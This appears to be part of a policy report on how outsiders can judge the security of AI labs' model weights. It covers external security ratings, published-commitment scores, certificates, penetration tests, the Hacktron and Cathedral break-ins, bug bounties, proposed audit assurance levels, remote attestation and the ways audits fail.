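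Nearly everyone who has produced this evidence has an interest in it. Bitsight published the Marsh McLennan study, although Marsh McLennan did not give it access to the claims data. Two of Liu's co-authors were affiliated with QuadMetrics, which sold security risk scores. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used Bitsight's data on nearly 37,000 organisations and had a co-author from Bitsight. It compared the components of the ratings with infections, which are much more common than serious breaches. In *Managing Cyber Risk*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the advisory firm ISS reports that companies with incidents had significantly lower scores on its own scale. The rating companies' own claims are larger. SecurityScorecard puts the risk of a company with an F at 13.8 times that of a company with an A.

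All these studies suggest that careless companies are broken into more often, as one would expect, but the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. *STRisk* (2024) found that adding social signals to a breach-risk model's technical ones corrected some bad predictions, and concluded that technical indicators alone are not sufficient.

### What the rated companies object to

Companies' most concrete complaint is that rating services blame them for problems on other people's machines. Liu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. When someone defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, the site was hosted on the network of Linode, a hosting company with many other customers. The researchers could not separate the city's addresses from the rest, so they counted Linode's whole network as the victim. They kept such cases because they would otherwise have had too few incidents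 to study.

Ten years later, three members of that team still described matching addresses to companies as error-prone. *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) explains that the official registries often list only the internet provider, that companies need not keep their entries current, and that cloud platforms move addresses rapidly between customers. The three tried to avoid the problem by examining the software on a company's website instead, since a domain name belongs to one owner. They report accurate predictions from this method, but it gives even less evidence about a company's internal systems.

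A second complaint is that services do not publish their formulas. Hanad and colleagues point out that a customer could work out the formula even from exact answers to questions such as "what would my score be if I fixed this?" They propose giving approximate answers from a separate model. In Swire's terms, a service's reasons for hiding its weights are mostly competitive, since attackers would gain little from them. The service can also argue that companies would fix only what counts towards the score if they knew the weights. But without the formula, a rated company cannot check whether it is being scored fairly.

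Services also often disagree. *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* (Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues, 2021) compared several services' reports on the same organisation and found that the scores were similar but did not fully converge. The consultancy CyberCompare asked several vendors to scan one test domain and got significantly different findings. This is more worrying than a difference in how services weight findings, because the vendors disagreed about what was on the domain.

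Some companies also suspect that buying from a rating service improves their score. The services sell ratings to the customers of rated companies, and sell the rated companies tools for monitoring and improving their scores. In June 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce published principles for fair and accurate security ratings, which the main services endorsed. Under these principles, a rated company may see its rating and the data behind a change in it, and may challenge mistakes. Services should validate their models, give notice of changes to them, and keep commercial relationships from affecting scores. They should not give third parties details that could lead directly to a break-in.

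The principles address the complaints about wrong addresses fairly well, because a company that finds a mistake can have it corrected. They do less about the other complaints, since they are voluntary and outsiders cannot confirm that a secret formula doesn't favor paying customers. Corrections can also reveal information about an AI lab's systems. The lab has to say which machines are its own to dispute an address, and a full list of corrections would identify its public systems. It should therefore ask how the service protects what it learns in a dispute.

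### What a scan of an AI lab shows

Outsiders have scanned AI companies and found weaknesses. In January 2025 the cloud security firm Wiz examined the public systems of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys. After Wiz alerted DeepSeek, the company closed the database and Wiz published the finding. Wiz needed no cooperation from DeepSeek to discover this failure to protect customer data.

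In November 2025 Wiz published a wider survey of the 50 private companies on the *Forbes* list of leading AI firms. It searched public code on GitHub for passwords and access keys, and reported that 65% of the companies had leaked genuine ones. Nearly half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no reply. Some of the leaked keys could have exposed training data or private models, according to Wiz.

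Wiz paid for this work, sells products that find such leaks, and had by then agreed to be bought by Google, which competes with several companies on the list. Wiz has an incentive to find problems, although a genuine key is hard to dispute. The survey also provides little evidence about frontier labs. Most of the 50 firms build products on other companies' models, and the list excludes Google and Meta because it covers only private companies. The 65% figure counts a company the same whether it leaked one key or a hundred, and whether the keys opened a test account or something important.

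Scans can prove that a weakness exists, but they give very little evidence of strength where labs need it most, in protecting model weights. The systems that hold the weights should not be reachable from the internet. If a lab keeps them at a cloud company, their addresses may belong to that company, and a rating service would credit or blame the wrong organisation. Scans also can't show how many people can reach the weights, what approvals they need or what alarms they might set off, so a lab could score well for its mail settings while letting 2,000 employees copy its best model.

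Insider threats are also invisible from outside. Linwei Ding copied Google's files with access he had through his job, and whoever hid the recording device at OpenAI needed to get into a conference room. Liu and colleagues left deliberate misuse by insiders out of their data, so their 90% figure does not cover such cases. They also wrote that their method was not designed to predict highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives. A good rating is therefore no evidence that a lab meets RAND's SL3 or higher.

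The rating may describe a larger organisation than the lab. A score for Google covers far more than Google DeepMind, and a score for SpaceX covers far more than xAI. The lab's suppliers usually have their own scores, but a customer can look these up only if it knows who the suppliers are, and a scan will reveal only some of them.

Good defences can lower a score. A lab that puts weak-looking decoy servers on the internet to catch intruders may lose points for unpatched software. The lab could explain the decoys to the rating service, but then more people would know where they are.

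### Scores built from documents

Outsiders judging how labs guard their weights have mostly relied on the labs' own statements. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and Apple made the same commitments in 2024. One was to protect unreleased weights by limiting access to people whose jobs require it, running an insider threat programme, and keeping the weights in a secure environment.

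Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far 16 companies had shown that they kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of them on the security of model weights, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

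Model weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 22.9%. The next lowest, on letting outsiders report flaws, averaged 34.4%, while labelling of AI-generated content averaged 92.2%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators on weight security, Amazon and Google each met one, and Meta met none.

The paper's summary gives an average of 17% rather than 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company that has full marks on weight security in the table of scores but is listed in the text among 11 companies with zero. Weight security ranks last either way. Several of the 16 companies develop few models or none, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so the low average partly reflects a promise that made little sense for some of the companies that signed it.

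A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough published evidence of a control, not that the control is missing. OpenAI, for example, got no mark for an insider threat programme, which may partly reflect its choice to withhold details of how it detects intruders. Anthropic got no mark for limiting access to weights, although it had publicly advocated two-party control.

Wang and colleagues accept that security can be a reason for silence, since complete openness about how a company protects its model weights could undermine that protection. But they note that each indicator had been met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could say more without harm. This argument is strong for indicators as general as these, and a company that will not say whether it has an insider threat programme deserves its low mark for openness.

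*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, is broader. It scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

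Protection against theft is only one element in this total. It belongs to the part on how companies treat risks, which also covers safeguards against misuse. The other three parts cover identifying risks, analysing them and governing the company, so the 34% is not a measure of Anthropic's security. The researchers also say that written commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

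In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, companies could explain practices they had not published. The panel had only public information about companies that did not answer. The grades also cover safety as a whole, so a lab's grade can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to security.

Two invented labs show what can go wrong when scorers rely on documents.

| | Lab C | Lab D |
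|---|---|---|
| Staff who could copy the weights without anyone's approval | None | 300 |
| Outside attempts to break in last year | Three, all of which failed | None arranged |
| What it has published | Nothing | "We limit access to our weights, store them securely and run an insider threat programme." |
| Score on the three White House indicators | 0% | Up to 100% |

Lab D's statement might be true if it limits access to the 300 people who use the weights. Lab C is much harder to steal from than Lab D, but it gets the lowest possible score.

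Real labs probably do not differ this neatly. A company with strong controls has something to write about, and one that misdescribes its controls risks a lawsuit like the one against SolarWinds. Published descriptions, especially specific ones, are therefore some evidence of security. But the document scores are much better evidence of accountability, meaning how much a lab has said that its staff, customers or a court could later hold it to.

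### Reading a score

Someone who comes across a security score for a lab can work through it in this order.

1. Find out what evidence went into it. An internet scan, a policy document, a survey answer and an authorised break-in support very different conclusions, and some indexes mix several of them.
2. Check what the score is about. It may cover the parent company instead of the lab, customer data instead of weights, or safety in general. If there is a separate mark for security, use that and ignore the total.
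3. Look at the date. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting documents in December 2024, five months before Anthropic published its fullest account of its controls. A scan can go out of date within days.
4. For every low mark, ask whether the lab failed a test or merely said nothing. If it said nothing, ask whether an answer would really have helped an attacker.
5. Turn multiples into chances. "Five times as likely" means about 7% a year if well-rated companies have incidents 1.5% of the time. The figure for a frontier lab could be much higher, because the studies mostly cover ordinary companies that face ordinary criminals.
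6. See who paid for the score and what they sell, and compare it with another service's. If the two disagree, ask for the underlying findings, since one of them may have the wrong addresses.
7. Take specific findings to the lab. "Your rating is 640" invites an argument about the formula. "This server has run outdated software for four months" has a checkable answer, and a lab that fixes the server within a day and explains the delay has given better evidence about its security team than the rating did.

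## Checking a claimed security level from inside

People who score labs from outside cannot see the systems that hold the model weights. To confirm that those systems meet the level the lab claims, such as RAND's SL3, someone has to examine them with the lab's permission and report a conclusion outsiders can rely on. The methods range from the certificates most software companies hold to hardware that can prove which program it is running.

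### Certificates

Business customers usually ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For SOC 2, an accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria from the American accountants' professional body. The security criteria are compulsory, but the company can leave out those on availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security. Certifiers check that the organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews the results. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between.

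Neither scheme refers to a particular class of attacker. A lab can meet the access criteria with a system that would stop a careless employee but not a criminal syndicate, so a certificate is not evidence of SL3.

The company also decides which systems the auditor examines. Suppose a lab gets a SOC 2 report on its chat service and the database of customer conversations, but leaves out the research servers where staff train new models. The report may be accurate and useful to customers worried about their conversations, but it contains no evidence on whether the model weights are protected from theft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this error a "boundary mismatch", in which a company protects its product well but its trade secrets badly.

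Auditors mostly test samples, so they can miss violations. If 2% of requests for the weights skip the required approval, an auditor who checks 25 requests at random has a 60% chance of finding no violations (0.98^25). Anyone shown a certificate should ask which systems it covers, for what period, and what exceptions the auditor noted. A lab can say, without helping an attacker, whether the certificate covers the servers holding its weights.

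### What a clean test is worth

In a penetration test, skilled people try to break in. Brundage and colleagues value this because testers look for unexpected failures and combine small weaknesses that a checklist would treat separately. But the result is easy to misread.

Suppose a lab is as likely to be strong as weak, and that testers get into a weak lab 70% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. Out of 100 labs, 50 are weak, and the testers get into 35 of them and fail at 15. They get into 5 of the 50 strong labs and fail at 45. Of the 60 labs the testers fail to get into, 45 are strong, so a clean test raises the chance that a lab is strong from 50% to 75%. If the testers get in, the chance that the lab is weak is 35 in 40, or 87.5%.

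The other rows in the table change one condition at a time.

| What the lab reports | Chance a weak lab could report it | Chance a strong lab could report it | Chance the lab is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean test | 30% | 90% | 75% |
| Two clean tests by independent teams | 9% | 81% | 90% |
| One clean test that left out suppliers and staff accounts | 70% | 95% | 58% |
| One clean test, after commissioning three and mentioning only the best | 66% | 99.9% | 60% |

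The starting estimate matters too. If outsiders had good reason to think the lab had only a 20% chance of being strong, one clean test would raise that to 43%, so the lab would still be more likely weak than strong.

These figures apply only to attackers about as capable as the testers. If a commercial team spends three weeks attacking a lab and fails, that can be some evidence for SL3, but it is little evidence that the lab could stop a state service that could spend years. A successful attack is informative at every level, because a lab whose weights a small team can copy is certainly not at SL4.

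In April 2026 OpenAI said that outside partners were helping to test its defences and assess its security, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). To use such a statement, a reader would need to know how many tests there were, what was off limits to the testers and what they gained access to.

A lab can also give testers an ordinary researcher's account and see whether they can reach the weights from there. This checks protection against disloyal employees, which a test from the internet does not.

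### Hacktron at OpenAI

Outsiders working under bug-bounty rules carried out the two best-documented tests of labs in 2026. The three Hacktron AI researchers who got into OpenAI's main code repository in July also took over employees' accounts on ChatGPT and on Codex, the company's programming tool. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) reports that the operation took less than three days and cost under $3,000 in AI usage.

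The researchers stopped once they had demonstrated the problem and quickly told OpenAI, according to Mediafax's *Război între AI-uri*. OpenAI closed the flaw within 14 hours and paid them $6,500. The payment covered only part of what they found, because one of the systems involved was formally outside the bounty programme, although that would not have stopped an intruder.

Hacktron's account also shows how quickly a test that finds no weakness can go out of date. The researchers made little progress with one Anthropic model, then switched to a more capable one that Anthropic released the same day, which succeeded in about three hours. OpenAI's defences had not changed in between, but someone who had stopped testing that morning might have reported that they held.

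The researchers stopped early, so their work does not show whether someone with the same access could have reached the weights. OpenAI says the weights are not in that repository.

### Cathedral at Anthropic

Cathedral Systems, a start-up whose founders used to work for the US Department of Government Efficiency, got into some of Anthropic's business systems through its bounty programme. It told Anthropic in early October and informed the suppliers whose software had the flaws, without naming them publicly, according to Inc. Russia. The Washington Post broke the story on 26 October, the day Anthropic published its share registration.

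The two companies agree on much of what happened. Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic says Cathedral reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which also held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models.

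Cathedral stresses that its AI agents needed less than 12 hours to get in. Anthropic replies that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Both can be true, since the 12 hours may not include the failed attempts. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

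Both companies have reasons to favor their own account. Cathedral sells security services and has contracts with three federal agencies, and its board includes Marc Andreessen, the investor who assumed that all American labs were fully penetrated. Anthropic was about to sell shares. An independent auditor could settle part of the dispute by comparing Cathedral's records with Anthropic's logs, but no such comparison is public.

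Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the report arrived, and that it shut off access the same day. That is good evidence that the monitoring works at least partly, though it is unclear what it missed. The company also disconnected the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had closed the gaps. It informed federal officials, according to UA.News' *Стартап Cathedral менш ніж за 12 годин дістав доступ до даних Anthropic*.

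Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, examined the findings and called them serious, and he thought Anthropic could have handled its outside suppliers better. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes another specialist, Darin Fredde, who credited Anthropic's response but wanted independent verification that the routes in are closed. A second test is stronger evidence of a repair than the supplier's own assurance.

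Neither break-in disproves a claim about weights, because neither reached them. Both cast doubt on any claim that covers research discussions or algorithmic secrets.

### Bug bounties

A bounty programme is a continuous test that anyone can join. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, OpenAI's security programme rewarded reports of 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, or between two and three a week. The count shows that people are looking for flaws and that OpenAI pays them, but not how many flaws remain. A rising count could mean either worse software or more researchers.

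SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that OpenAI raised its top bug bounty reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025. On 2 November 2026 it raised the smaller rewards too. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn a basic reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can earn up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that the $172,000 is an illustration, not a sum OpenAI has paid.

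In another of OpenAI's illustrations, a flaw that lets someone take over a ChatGPT account with one click would have earned $6,500 before and could now earn $51,577. Hacktron's $6,500 was little more than twice the upper limit of its AI costs, not counting the time of three specialists. OpenAI promised to top up rewards from the previous 30 days, but it had already paid Hacktron by September. Higher rewards will not exceed what a state would pay for the weights, but they should attract honest researchers who could not previously afford to look. Park and Park's model predicts that this group will stay away from closed systems.

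Bounties work best for products that strangers can reach, and their rules determine what researchers look at. An undated version of Anthropic's bounty policy offers a discretionary $100 for flaws that third parties fix. If that rule applied in October, researchers had little financial reason to look for the kind of weakness Cathedral found.

OpenAI announced on the same day in November that Cathedral's researchers would work alongside its own teams, using OpenAI's models to challenge its defences. Cathedral's chief executive said the work would include testing fixes, which addresses Fredde's concern. OpenAI also plans to publish how it organised an earlier security exercise and which tools it used, according to India TV's *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws*. Other companies may learn from the method, but they would need the results to judge OpenAI's security.

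### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go much further, verifying a company's claims and judging its practices using information the public cannot see. Their proposal covers information security, misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The security part covers sabotage of models and theft of weights, research secrets and customer data. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, so they have an interest in a larger market for such work.

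They argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An audit might cover the public version of a model but miss an internal research version or a copy of customised weights in a customer's data centre.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. An AAL describes how much confidence an audit deserves, while RAND's levels describe how strong the defences are. The two scales are separate, so an audit at a low AAL might conclude that a lab is at SL4. A complete claim includes both levels, for example "SL3, audited at AAL-2".

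| Level | Duration | Access | What it could catch | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Testing access to one system, some internal documents, written statements from the company | Obvious gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Deeper system access, security documents, incident records, interviews with staff | Negligence and basic failures of controls | Problems in areas it did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
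| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment | Elaborate deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

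An AAL-1 audit would add little to a lab's claim that its weights are secure, since the auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so AAL-2 is probably the lowest level that can test a claim of SL3. A lab that claims to stop state attackers and their recruits would need AAL-3, where auditors directly verify all the important parts of its security. The cost should not deter a frontier lab, since a $1 million audit is about 1.3% of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

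The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it estimated that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. It also estimated that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with large investments soon. It counts a review of an Anthropic report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, among the first AAL-1 audits. That report was about sabotage by Anthropic's own models, not theft.

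### A public summary and a private report

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary or a redacted version. Here is how that might look for an invented lab that claims SL3.

| Subject | Public summary | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All copies of the lab's three largest models, except those at one supplier that refused access | Where each copy is, and the supplier's name |
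| Assurance | AAL-2, over five months | Whom the auditors interviewed and what they examined |
| Result | Two controls failed at first, and both passed a second test after repairs | Which controls, and how they failed |
| Conclusion | The evidence supports SL3 outside the excluded supplier | The reasoning for each control |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if the lab moves its weights | The exact changes that would cancel the conclusion |

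The summary is useful to a customer or regulator and would hardly help an intruder. The exclusion is the only awkward line in it, but without that line readers would think the audit had covered every copy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. They would also let the company correct factual errors before publication, but not influence the conclusions.

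Confidentiality agreements can prevent even a careful auditor from publishing. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to tell a developer about a security flaw first and generally to tell the public within 60 days, except where a binding agreement requires silence. The policy covers flaws in AI systems, not company networks, but the same conflict would arise in a security audit. The lab and the auditor should therefore agree before work starts to publish the summary whatever the result.

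### Proving which software a server runs

Audits go out of date partly because engineers keep changing the software. Remote attestation lets someone check a computer's software at any time without visiting it.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and publishes what others need to recognise its signatures.
2. When the computer starts, the hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing even one character of the software gives a different fingerprint.
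3. The person checking sends a random number. The chip signs it together with the fingerprint, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software that experts have already examined.

Apple lets the public check such a system, Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024. The system handles AI requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or Mac can run. Apple publishes the software for these servers and records each version's fingerprint in a public log, which is designed so that Apple cannot remove an entry without being noticed. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running a version in the log can read it. Researchers can run the software on their own Macs, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

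Outsiders acting in good faith can therefore test the design of Private Cloud Compute without permission, which they can't do with a lab's internal network. Its security depends on secret keys rather than a secret design, as Kerckhoffs recommended. But attestation proves only which software is running, not that the software has no flaws. Users also have to trust the chips, which Apple designs too.

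A lab could use the same method without publishing its software. Auditors would examine the program that requires two people to approve access to the weights, and record the program's fingerprint. Outsiders could then check every day that the servers still run the version the auditors approved. This check would not reveal a forgotten backup on another machine, so the lab would also need an audit that looks for every copy of the weights. For similar reasons, Brundage and colleagues combine hardware attestation with physical inspections at AAL-4.

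Related hardware could also protect the lab's secrets from its auditors. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that uses protected areas of Nvidia chips to let an evaluator and a company work together while each keeps its own material secret. So far they have used it only on small systems outside production.

### Duties and pledges

Illinois will require yearly audits of frontier developers from 2028. If an auditor measures a developer against its own published safety framework, the audit covers only the security commitments in that framework, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily. Brundage and colleagues found that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice all fully include information security as a subject, but none sets a RAND level that an auditor could test.

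California's registry of auditors covers the labs' security only indirectly. It can help a customer find out who did an audit, but being listed does not make an auditor competent to test defences against a state.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. "Internal controls" could easily include protection of the weights, but the phrase does not require any particular test. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that defined its controls narrowly would face only criticism.

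Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators who work inside a company for months could notice things a visiting auditor would miss. But the pledge arose from concern about the pace of AI development, and evaluators who are there to study models may lack the skills and authority to test a network's security. They also become insiders, so a lab should limit their access to the weights as it would anyone else's.

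Before relying on any of these measures, an outsider should ask the lab whether the auditor's written instructions cover theft of model weights and, if so, which attackers they consider.

### How audits fail

Auditors usually depend on fees from the companies they audit. An auditor with three clients that each pay $1 million a year would lose a third of its income by offending one of them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed accounting fraud, as warnings. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and industry, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also want a supervisor for auditors, modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms. Security audits have one advantage over accounting audits, because a second team can repeat a break-in attempt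 and expose an auditor who approved weak defences.

Few people are qualified to do this work. Someone who knows how intelligence services attack may have learned it in government, and the proposal expects AAL-4 auditors to need security clearances. Suppose an AAL-2 audit takes eight specialists six months, or four person-years of work. Auditing nine labs every year would then take 36 full-time specialists, and the waiting periods that protect independence would rule out some candidates. AI tools may reduce the work, as Cathedral's 12 hours suggest, but someone still has to decide whether a finding matters. If demand grows faster than the supply of specialists, audits will probably become cheap and follow a checklist.

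An audit report can become a target for attackers because the full version lists the lab's weaknesses in one place, and an audit firm with several clients holds several such lists. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and giving different auditors different parts of the system. A lab could also keep the only full copy and let its board and regulators read it on its premises. It should repair the worst weaknesses before the auditors write the final version.

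An auditor's conclusions can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. If a hypothetical lab makes three significant changes a week and each has a 0.5% chance of undermining the auditor's conclusion, the conclusion has an 82% chance of still holding after three months and a 46% chance after a year. At those rates, a three-year certificate looks optimistic.

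The proposal would check the parts of a company that change quickly more often than those that change slowly. It counts security posture among the slow ones, which auditors might examine once or twice a year, with extra reviews after incidents and major releases. That may be often enough for the lab's own arrangements, but attackers' tools can change faster. Hacktron's researchers got in with a model released that same day. A major improvement in AI systems that find flaws should therefore also trigger a new test. The lab should put an expiry date on the public summary and mark it as withdrawn when its conditions no longer hold, or people will go on citing a level that nobody has rechecked.
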